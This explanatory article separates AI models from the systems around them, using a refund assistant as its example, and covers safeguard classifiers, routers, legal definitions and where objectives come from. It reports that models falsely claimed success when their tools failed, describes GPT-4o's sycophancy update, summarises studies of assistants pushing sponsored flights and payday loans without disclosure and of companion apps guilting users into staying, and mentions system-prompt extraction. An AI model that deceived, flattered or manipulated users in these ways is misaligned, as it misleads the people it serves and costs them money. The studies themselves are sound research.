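Some checks reduce what the model can get wrong. In OpenAI's example of a refund, if the customer has already picked an order from a menu, the refund tool shouldn't require the model to supply an order number, because the code already has it and can add it. The model then can't cause a refund for the wrong order by mixing up two order numbers. OpenAI also offers a strict mode, which makes each request fit the declared format, so that an amount is always a number. But a correctly formatted request can still be for €2,400 when the fare was €240. To catch that, the code has to compare the amount with the booking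 and with the travel company's limit.

Sun and colleagues made the same point about game-playing models, writing that the capacity to act "resides in the system, not in the model". This describes the mechanism correctly, but it is less reassuring than it may sound. If the harness carries out every request without a check, every payment the model requests is made. Because the request and the payment are separate steps, a check can be added between them, but someone still has to write it.

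A broken tool can also cause trouble, because a model can write "Your refund is on its way" whether or not any payment has gone through. OpenAI tested for this kind of failure by switching off tools, such as a web browser, or making them return error codes, and then measuring how often the answers were deceptive. It reported rates of 61% for o3, an older model, and 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which it had rewarded in training for admitting that it could not finish a task. The tasks involved browsing rather than payments, but even the lower rate would be too high for a company that handles refunds. The software firm could avoid the problem by taking the confirmation message from the payment service, not the model.

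Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead of in the developer's own code. The servers often carry out several requests in a row, and the developer receives only the outcome. The developer's software runs certain other tools, such as those for controlling a desktop or keeping notes, but Anthropic publishes the format of the requests and trains Claude on thousands of successful runs that use it. Claude uses these tools more reliably than custom-made equivalents, according to Anthropic, so the model's parameters partly reflect the software the company expects to surround it.

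### Filters, records and memory

A filter can be a simple rule. For example, the refund assistant's code might block any reply that mentions an amount different from the one the payment service confirmed. Other filters are trained models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks Claude Fable 5 for help with certain biology tasks or when its output is harmful. If a classifier detects either, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead.

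In that post, Anthropic writes both that "the system switches" to a less capable model and that "the model re-routes the user's request". The first description is the accurate one, because the switch happens in the software that receives the classifier's result and selects which model runs next.

Filters block some harmless requests and let some dangerous ones through. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including many harmless questions about symptoms and lab results. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules behind the classifier, retrained it and found in its own tests that switches over biology had fallen by about 85%. That is a large gain for users, but the effect on safety is harder to judge because Anthropic gives no matching figure for dangerous requests that get through. It reports only that it checked that the new classifier would still generally flag them.

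A filter's position also affects what it can catch. Checking the customer's message is quick but cannot catch mistakes in the model's reply. Checking the reply can, but many products display text while the model is still producing it, so a late block may leave half an answer on the screen. To avoid showing customers part of a false promise, the refund assistant could hold back each reply until the check is complete, which would add a few seconds to the wait.

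Developers can mistake a filter's block for a refusal by the model itself. According to Anthropic, its API labels both "refusal" and identifies the classifier responsible for a block in a separate field. A developer who records only the label would be unable to tell later whether the model or the filter was responsible.

This is one reason for keeping detailed logs. A useful log contains the full context that went into the model, the model's exact version and settings, each tool request and its result, and every decision by a filter. The customer's question alone is not enough to reproduce a reply, because sampling may produce a different one and the refund policy may have changed. The record is also split between the laboratory, which has the text that passed through its API, and the travel company, which has the bookings.

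Logs also create privacy problems. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that with Fable 5 and models at least as capable, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days to help manage malicious activity and does not train new models on it. A person who types medical details into a travel company's chat window is unlikely to know that another company will store them for a month.

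Stored memory reaches the model through its context, like any other input. The model's parameters stay fixed, so when a chatbot appears to remember a customer, some software has saved a note about her and put it back into the input. With Anthropic's memory tool, the developer's application stores the notes. A mistaken note that the customer always buys refundable tickets, for example, could distort every later conversation until someone deletes it.

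### What the interface lets through

An interface passes inputs to the model and returns its outputs. A chat window accepts typed text, may also accept files, and displays the model's response as text. An API lets other programs send inputs and receive outputs. Microphones, cameras and other sensors turn sound and light into data, so a person can speak to a chatbot or a robot can locate a box.

Some interfaces let a model operate software built for people. A program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which responds with a request to click at a certain point or type certain words. The program carries out the request and takes another screenshot. With such an interface, the refund assistant could work with an old booking system that has no API. It would also be harder to limit than an assistant that only has a tool for issuing refunds, because it could click any button on the screen.

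The interface often limits what people can ask more than the model does. Suppose the travel company offers three buttons, for cancelled, delayed and changed flights. A customer who missed her flight because of a death in the family has no button that fits her situation. If the company adds a text box but no way to attach files, she can explain what happened but can't send the death certificate, even if the model could process a picture of it.

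Commercial products restrict people in similar ways. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna. Developers can use all three through the API, but OpenAI says nobody can select Terra or Luna in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

The interface also affects what people can notice. A customer using the refund assistant sees the reply but not the system prompt, the retrieved passages or the tool requests, so she can't tell whether the assistant looked at her booking before answering. Showing the booking reference and the policy date on the screen would let her catch some errors without any change to the model.

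Anthropic's Fable 5 had safeguards against certain requests about developing advanced language models, and users could not see when these took effect. In June 2026, after complaints, Anthropic changed the interface to show users every switch to another model, according to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a Hacker News repost of the company's announcement.

Anthropic's apps and API handle blocked requests differently. According to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the apps normally move a blocked request to an Opus model, show a notice and label the answer. In the API, this happens only if the developer has set it up. Otherwise, the developer's code receives a response with status code 200, which normally means success on the web, and must check a separate field to learn why the output stopped. If the code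 doesn't check that field, the product could show users a blank message with no explanation.

### Systems with several models

The refund assistant contains more than one model if it uses an embedding model for retrieval and a classifier as a filter. Engineers call such combinations compound AI systems. IBM's *What are compound AI systems?* traces the idea to a 2024 blog post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab, which proposed that combining language models with retrieval and other tools could produce better results. Choudhry, Choukse and colleagues, in *Towards Resource-Efficient Compound AI Systems*, use the term the same way but argue that current designs waste computing power because developers tie an application's logic too closely to the details of how it runs.

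One reason to use several language models is cost. A question about opening hours can go to a smaller model than a dispute over a missed connection. Suppose an exchange costs 2.8 cents with a large model and a tenth of that with a small one. If the small model can handle 80% of the questions, the average cost falls to about 0.8 cents. A router sorts the questions, using each message and some facts about the conversation to select a model. Without a router, the firm must pay for the large model every time, accept weaker answers or ask customers to choose.

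When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, it used a router to select which model would respond. GPT-5 included a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and smaller versions of both for users who had reached a usage limit. According to OpenAI, the router selected a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on evidence from use, including how often people switched models by hand and whether answers were correct. Developers who used the API chose a model themselves.

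The router was meant to simplify things for users. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess". The launch drew a backlash, and within days OpenAI gave users back some control. The Decoder reported that they could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, and could hover over a button to see which model had produced an answer.

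A router that sends a hard question to the fast model produces a poor answer even though both models are working as intended. Without that label, the user sees only the name GPT-5, so she will blame GPT-5 and cannot know that another model behind the same name might have done better.

Claude's apps now switch models for safety as well as for convenience. With Fable 5 and 5.1, classifiers check every request and everything else in the context, including stored memory, files and search results. According to Anthropic, text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. Biology requests go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes it back. The classifier may then be triggered again, because the software resends the original request as part of the history. If the user turns off automatic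 switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation.

ChatGPT users have regained some of the choice. By December 2026, Plus subscribers could set how much the model thinks, up to a level called High, and those on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans could also choose Extra High or Pro. The setting also affects which model they get. According to OpenAI, when a user selects GPT-6, the levels from Instant to Extra High run on GPT-6 Sol and the Pro level runs on GPT-6 Astra. Usage limits still trigger automatic changes. On the $200 plan, someone who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro continues with GPT-5.6 at medium thinking, so the same question can go to a different model later in the week.

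These changes also show that a function can move from the surrounding software into the model. In 2025, quick answers and long reasoning came from separate GPT-5 models, and OpenAI planned to combine them into one. In GPT-6, a single model covers the range from Instant to Extra High, and a setting does much of what the router once did. *AI System to Model Innovation*, a policy paper from Georgetown University's CSET, suggests that governments watch research communities that promote compound systems for early signs of what leading models will later be able to do. That advice would have worked in this case, though one product's history is weak evidence for a general rule.

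## Which parts belong to the model and which to the rest of the system?

Sun and colleagues distinguish AI models from AI systems by what each consists of. They define a model as trained parameters together with the architecture needed to run them. They define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. A list of functions can't show where the model ends, because a function can move from the surrounding software into the model.

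They call these definitions operational, meaning people can use them to recognise a model or a system in practice. To guide later revisions, they also give looser, conceptual definitions, in which a model is the reasoning or knowledge core of a system. The operational definitions cover only trained neural networks, such as language models, and wouldn't fit the hand-written, rule-based programs that the OECD definition also covers.

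### From the OECD memorandum to a test

The EU's AI Act uses the term "AI model" to define a general-purpose AI model but, as Sun and colleagues point out, does not define "AI model" itself. They started from the OECD's 2024 memorandum, which describes a model as a core component whose parameters usually stop changing once developers have built it.

Sun and colleagues turned this into three criteria. A part belongs to the model if it is a core component for making inferences, it has parameters that change in training, and those parameters usually stay fixed in use. The OECD gave no test for "core component", so Sun and colleagues count a part as core if the system can't perform inference without it, and as a component if it belongs to the system's lasting configuration, not to a temporary state of a computation.

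A later, shorter version of the test requires a part to be a component of the system and to consist of trained parameters. One advantage is that a model that keeps learning after release clearly still counts as a model. But dropping the word "core" causes problems with filters.

Architecture fails this test because engineers choose it and training doesn't change it. Sun and colleagues still count it as part of the model, because parameters can't be used to compute anything without a specification of how to apply them. They define architecture as the full specification of connections and operations, which is more specific than a label such as "transformer" that covers a family of designs.

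| Part | What it is | Part of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets | Yes | They are trained parameters |
| Activations | Intermediate results inside the network | No | They depend on each input |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | No | It is text |
| Temperature | A setting for randomness | No | An operator can change it at any time |
| Retrieval database | Documents that the software searches | No | It is stored data |
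| Fine-tuning adapter | Extra weights attached to a finished model | Yes | Training sets them, and they don't work alone |
| Mixture of experts | A network with many subnetworks, of which only some run for each token | Yes, as one model | The subnetworks produce one inference together |
| Filter | A check on inputs or outputs | In some cases | Only some filters have trained parameters |

Engineers often say "model activations", but Sun and colleagues exclude activations from the model, partly because they don't persist after the computation. A provider that caches a repeated prompt may keep some activations for later requests, but these are still excluded because they are not trained parameters.

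An adapter lets a firm fine-tune a large model cheaply. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weights stay frozen, and training sets only two small grids of numbers for each large grid that it adjusts:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is a grid of original weights, BA is the product of the two small grids, and W′ is the adjusted grid. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many, yet their product can adjust every weight in W. An adapter is useless without the model it adjusts, so Sun and colleagues treat the two as one model. If the software firm trained an adapter on old refund conversations, the firm would control one part of the refund assistant's model and the laboratory would control the rest.

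In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a small routing mechanism picks a few of them for each token, which saves computing power. The experts count as one model by Sun and colleagues' definition, even though the name suggests a team of models. Under that definition, trained parts form one model when they work together to produce a single inference and can't produce it on their own.

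Sun and colleagues class the system prompt as an input rather than a component of the system in their table, but in their text they allow that a prompt stored with the deployment's configuration can be a core component. The text's position is better, at least for the refund assistant, because the software firm writes the assistant's prompt once, stores it and sends it with every request, whereas a customer's question arrives from outside.

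The prompt isn't part of the model, because it consists of text. In a technique called prompt tuning, however, training produces a block of numbers that replaces written instructions at the start of the input. By the same test, this block would be part of the model because it consists of numbers rather than text, although it does much the same job as a system prompt.

### Filters, routers, memory and tools

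A filter that applies a fixed rule contains no model, but Sun and colleagues classify trained filters in more than one way. Under the three criteria, they find it unclear whether a filter is "core" and answer "maybe". Under the shorter test, they answer "yes in some cases". Later, they class output filters and guardrails as "system-level components rather than parts of the model itself".

The rule about single inferences removes most of the confusion. For example, a classifier that screens messages to the refund assistant is a separate model inside the same system, because it produces its own label and could do so with the language model switched off. Its trained parameters aren't part of the language model.

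The rule gives a stranger result for a small classifier that reads the language model's activations. The classifier can't run alone, so the two together would form one model that produces labels, while the language model alone would still be the model that produces text. This isn't a contradiction, because Sun and colleagues allow one model to contain another, but the number of models in a system would depend on which output you consider.

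OpenAI's router for GPT-5 resembles the routing inside a mixture of experts, but the test gives a different result for it. Each model behind the router could answer a question alone, so the system contained several models. The router was another model if it had trained parameters of its own, and ordinary software if it consisted of hand-written rules. On this test, "GPT-5" in ChatGPT was the name of several models, although Bengio and colleagues use it as their example of a model.

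If stored memory consists of notes that the software adds to the context, those notes are data and belong to the system. But a developer could instead train a small adapter for each customer, and then a customer's preference for vouchers would be part of the model. Anyone who wanted to find or delete that preference would need to know which method the developer had used.

Tools are the least settled case. Sun and colleagues list tool-use mechanisms among the usual components of an agent, but when discussing limitations they leave open whether the tools available to an agent are part of the system. They also leave open whether retrieval data is part of it, although their own test counts a database built into the deployment as a component.

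The boundary is hard to draw partly because "tool" has several meanings. For the refund assistant, it could mean the description in the model's input, the code that carries out a request, or the payment service the code calls. The description and the code easily fit the definition of a system, since the software firm wrote both to connect the model to the outside world. The payment service serves many other businesses and would operate without the assistant, so it seems better to count it as part of the environment. The same reasoning would put the uploaded refund policy inside the system and the public web outside it.

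### Rival definitions

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, draw the boundary differently. Their paper, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, defines a system as a model's weights and architecture plus any "system parameters", mainly standing prompts and retrieval databases. A model with no system parameters therefore still counts as a system.

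They chose this wider unit because prompts and databases strongly affect what a system can do, so one configuration of a model may be safe to release when another is not. They also note that researchers sometimes count a retrieval database among a model's parameters.

In another respect, Sharkey and colleagues define a system more narrowly than Sun and colleagues do. They treat internet access, interfaces and guardrails separately, as affordances, which they define as a system's resources and opportunities for affecting the world. In their example, a system that can't add two six-digit numbers could browse to an online calculator. On this view, the refund assistant's payment tool would affect its affordances, and auditors should re-examine the assistant whenever the software firm adds such a tool, even if the model and its prompt stay the same.

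People disagree about whether a bare model counts as a system largely because they have different purposes. An auditor may want to examine a model before anyone has built a product around it, so it helps if rules for systems already apply at that stage. A legislature that gives separate duties to model makers and system makers needs categories that don't overlap. The AI Act separates the two in a recital, which states that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Sun and colleagues follow the Act, arguing that a model in isolation doesn't interact with an environment.

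Their definition answers a question the OECD left open, which is how little a model needs around it to become a system. An interface and a working connection are enough. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that academics who demonstrate their model on a website may be publishing an AI system as the Act defines it, and that uploading a model to certain repositories could have the same effect. The laboratory's API would also count as a system under Sun and colleagues' definition.

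In *Pinning Down an Octopus*, Tomić and Štimac (2025) ask which features of AI systems will stay the same as products change. Drawing on interviews, policy papers and their own experience, they conclude that an AI system has three permanent components: a decision model, data and an interface.

The decision model includes the network that produces probabilities and the rule that turns them into a choice. In a tool that reads medical scans, the rule may be a threshold above which the software flags an area. In a language model, it is the rule for sampling tokens. Sun and colleagues would leave the threshold outside the model, as they do with temperature. Regulators have good reason to examine the network and the threshold together, because changing the threshold can determine whether anyone notices a tumour.

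The two papers agree more about training data than their definitions suggest. Tomić and Štimac place it in the decision model because it helps determine what the network learns, and Sun and colleagues also treat it as within the scope of the model. But Tomić and Štimac also discuss training data under "data", so their components overlap. Their "interface" covers how people interact with a system, so the code that issues a refund has no obvious place in their scheme. The scheme is more useful as a list of things to inspect than as a way to separate the model from the rest of the system.

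### "Model" as the name of a product

Companies use the word "model" more loosely than any of these definitions. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It described them as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. By Sun and colleagues' test, these are two systems built around one model, though customers know them as two models.

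A single product name can also cover several models. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, a weaker model answers it instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the blocked requests at launch included some about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Anthropic said its safeguards took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average, but blocked requests can make up a large share of a test that concentrates on those subjects. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the stronger model or a weaker one.

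Instructions may come with the product as well. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API without supplying it. GPT-5 gave the correct date, and did so again when he added his own system prompt. Fixed parameters can't contain today's date, so some software must have added it. The experiment is good evidence of a hidden date but gives little evidence of what other instructions there might be. A customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum, in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, that the added date conflicted with the one in their test prompts, and asked for a way to turn it off.

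Developers' documents reflect this drift. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has published "system cards" since GPT-4, and that Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still used "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, even though the card describes product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues don't object to companies selling a bundle, but they insist that calling it a model doesn't change what it contains.

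Some legislators have written the wide meaning of "model" into law. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system", and the rest of its definition is nearly identical to the OECD's wording for an AI system. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. Read literally, this definition would make the whole refund assistant a model.

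Both laws also use the narrow meaning. They define a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, and they refer to harm that a model causes "in combination with other software", which makes sense only if the model is separate from that software. The inconsistency probably causes few problems in practice, because the main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the software firm isn't one of them. A law with a lower threshold would need a more precise definition.

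### Can one line serve engineers and lawyers?

Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues, who analysed successive drafts of the AI Act, argue that the law can work only if both AI experts and lawyers can understand its definitions. Trained parameters meet this standard fairly well, because an engineer can identify the files that contain them and a company can document who trained them and when. A court would find it much harder to decide whether a part belonged to a system's "reasoning core".

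But the test doesn't show who controlled a part, which is usually what lawyers want to know. Only the laboratory can change its hidden instructions and filters, even though they are outside the model. The software firm, meanwhile, controls an adapter it trained, which is inside the model. A rule that made the laboratory responsible for everything in the model and the software firm responsible for everything else would therefore hold the wrong company responsible in both cases.

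Sun and colleagues don't propose such a rule. They accept that companies may divide responsibilities by contract, as long as an identifiable party bears each obligation, and they endorse a proposal that model providers state in their documentation where the model ends. If a law needs to cover more than the technical meaning of "model" allows, they advise legislators to add the extra cases openly or coin a new term rather than stretch the word the way the California and New York definitions do.

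They also treat the boundary as provisional, writing that "the definition should be revised or abandoned" if technology changes so much that the boundary no longer matches real differences in control or responsibility. They expect their framework to last at least five to ten years, which may be optimistic. It still applies after GPT-6's single model replaced GPT-5's router, since the same test can be used on the new design. Models that trained continually on each customer's conversations would be a harder case. The refund assistant's parameters would then partly reflect what the travel company's customers had typed, and the laboratory could no longer describe the model without knowing how other people had used it.

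## Where do a system's objectives come from?

In the OECD definition, objectives belong to the AI system as a whole. They can enter at almost any stage, from the formula a laboratory uses in training to the last message a customer types, and a person who sets one objective may know nothing about the others.

### The OECD's four kinds of objective

In its 2024 memorandum on the definition, the OECD sorts objectives by how they get into a system.

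- Encoded directly: a developer states the goal in the program, for example as a function to maximise. Simple classifiers, game-playing programs and planning algorithms work this way.
- Implicit in rules: a driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights. The rule helps the car obey the law and avoid accidents, but the program doesn't state either aim.
- Implicit in training data: a language model learns to produce plausible responses by imitating human writing, so its goals come from the data without anyone programming them.
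- Not fully known in advance: a recommender system may use reinforcement learning to narrow down what one person likes, so its developers can't list all its objectives at release.

The OECD adds that user prompts supplement the objectives set by a system's design. If a customer asks the refund assistant to get her money back by Friday, meeting that deadline becomes one of the system's objectives, though none of the three companies specified it.

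A system can have several kinds of objectives, and the categories overlap. A language model's objective is partly explicit, because its developers write down a function to optimise. But the OECD has good reason to call it implicit in the data, because the function rewards only a close match to the data, whatever they contain.

### What training optimises

Pre-training reduces a quantity that engineers call the loss. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss is

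L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and p_θ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the text, given all the tokens before it. Suppose the network gives "refund" a probability of 0.67 and "credit" 0.09, as in the earlier example. If the training text continues with "refund", that token adds about 0.4 to the loss. If it continues with "credit", it adds about 2.4. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss.

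The laboratory chooses the loss formula, which doesn't refer to truth or to customers. If the training data include emails promising refunds that a company never paid, predicting those promises lowers the loss. Anyone can look up the formula, but few outsiders see the data.

Reinforcement learning instead raises the average reward for the model's responses, usually minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

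J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is a response, r is the reward, and E is the average over many prompts and responses. π_θ gives the current model's probabilities for possible responses, and π_ref gives the starting model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart these two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The laboratory chooses β, which sets how strongly the formula penalizes drift from the starting model. Any reward is an imperfect measure of a good answer, so without this penalty, training may produce strange responses that exploit a flaw in the scoring.

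For a single prompt, the mix of responses that maximises this objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose the starting model gives a frank reply 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for frankness and 2 for flattery. With β at 1, the best mix contains 23% flattering replies. With β at 0.5 it contains 45%, and with β at 0.25 it contains 86%. A laboratory could therefore turn an occasional habit into the usual one without changing the reward at all.

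The people who rate responses, including ordinary users, help to set this goal without knowing how the laboratory combines their judgements.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then available in ChatGPT. The updated model's training had rewarded the wrong thing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

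OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. One ChatGPT update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how recent the data were. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

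Changing the weights given to different signals can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply at 1 and a flattering one at 0.4, while users' ratings score them at 0.3 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on the ratings, the frank reply wins, 0.86 to 0.50. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering one wins, 0.70 to 0.58. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI did not publish its actual weights in this account.

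OpenAI's tests before the launch did not stop the update. The company had no test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The user trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had favoured.

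Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Fortune also reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. These differences are weak evidence that the original prompt caused the flattery, since OpenAI had edited the prompt to fix the problem.

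OpenAI's account is the best evidence available, though the company calls it an early assessment and outsiders can't rerun the training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to change both its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

### Goals that come in after training

For the refund assistant, the goals come from at least six places.

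| Where the goal enters | Example | Who sets it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Predict the next token | The laboratory | Anyone can see the formula, but few can see the data |
| Reward training | Score well with raters, users and automatic checks | The laboratory, using other people's judgements | The laboratory, and others if it publishes details |
| System prompt | Be generous with refunds | The software firm | The software firm, and the laboratory in the text it receives, but usually not the customer |
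| Product settings | Reply quickly, or pay no more than €500 | The software firm and the travel company | Staff with access to the settings |
| Business measures | Keep customers and spend less on refunds | Managers at the travel company | The travel company and perhaps its investors |
| User prompt | Get my money back by Friday | The customer | The customer and any company that logs the message |

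A system prompt can add a goal in one sentence, without retraining the model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 by updating the system prompt for its default personality.

Product settings can change a system's priorities without stating them in words. In January 2026, OpenAI lowered the thinking time at the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally lowered the Extended setting, which it restored on 4 February. For several weeks, users who chose Extended to get more careful answers received less computation than intended.

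Business measures usually influence a system through people's decisions. Suppose the travel company judges its managers by how many customers accept a voucher instead of cash. A manager might then ask the software firm to have the assistant mention vouchers first. The model's input would contain the instruction about vouchers but not the reason for it.

Advertising gives the makers of chatbots a similar incentive. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), internal OpenAI documents obtained by The Information projected that the company would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts on American users of ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month plans. It promised to label the adverts, keep them separate from the chatbot's answers and not show them near sensitive subjects such as mental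 health.

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a section titled "No other objectives" commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A labelled advert beside an answer is compatible with this promise. It is harder to check whether some commercial measure affects the reward signals, since users can't see those signals. OpenAI also decides which time on the site counts as beneficial.

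### When the system prompt favours the company

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the company's interest conflicts with the user's. They gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the assistant to favour those airlines but did not require it to. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to recommend either a cheaper one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

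The experiment included 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and customer type. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that a model's preference for a particular brand would not distort the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, customers who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, and those who seemed poor got it 49% of the time. Rewording the system prompt made no significant difference.

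Direct instructions to put one side first had more effect. Most models recommended fewer sponsored flights when the prompt told them to act only for the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often did the opposite, recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A software firm that wrote such a prompt would therefore need to test it.

To estimate how much each model's choices depended on the two sides' interests, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the commission from 1% to 20%. They then fitted this model of the choice:

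P(sponsored) = σ(α + β · ΔU_user + γ · ΔU_company)

Here ΔU is how much better off the user or the company would be with the sponsored flight, and σ turns the total into a probability. (This β is unrelated to the penalty in reward training.) A high α means the model tends to recommend sponsored flights regardless of the amounts involved.

Most models had a moderate to high α. Their recommendations usually depended on the customer's wealth, but less consistently on the commission. This is more consistent with a system that follows an instruction to favour certain airlines than with one that maximises the company's income. Wu and colleagues caution that a model which nearly always recommends the sponsored flight has little room to respond to a higher commission.

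In another test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight. These replies contained no false details about either flight, but on average 65% of them did not disclose the sponsorship and 21% concealed the price. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed the sponsorship in these replies, although it was one of the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight in the first test.

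In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. They ran each experiment 100 times per model. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. When the user added about thirty tokens asking for a neutral comparison table first, the average fell to 1.0%. For the two OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero.

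This illustrates the OECD's point about user prompts. The system prompt still encouraged sponsored flights, but a customer's short request outweighed it. The customer has to think of asking, though, and most people who want a cheap flight would assume the assistant was already comparing prices.

In one experiment, every sponsor sold something harmful. The system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders, which offer short and very expensive loans, and the user described money troubles. Maier and colleagues counted promotions of these lenders in all 200 replies from the OpenAI models and in 958 of 1,000 from the others. They searched for keywords, so a warning against a lender would also count as a promotion. They checked 30 replies and put this error below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish such a low rate. Even an error several times larger would not change the main result.

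These studies used older models, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in early 2026. The exact rates they found may not apply to GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, but the studies show that a mild instruction from a company can cost users money even when a reply contains nothing false.

### When a user says goodbye

Companion apps are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many earn money from adverts, subscriptions or extras, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six popular apps did when a user tried to leave.

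GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to farewells per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss by leaving.

Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used at least one tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, had no such replies. It focuses on wellness, operates as a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time.

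De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with Flourish as support for their view that a company's aims affect how its app behaves. This is plausible, but one app is a weak basis for comparison, and the results do not closely match the apps' business models. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts, yet Chai had a lower rate of clingy replies than Replika and Character.ai, neither of which did. The clingy replies could have come from reward training for longer chats, the instructions for a particular character, or romantic fiction in the training data, and an audit of replies can't separate these causes.

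In a second study, which tested whether the tactics work, 1,161 participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Those who received an ordinary goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds.

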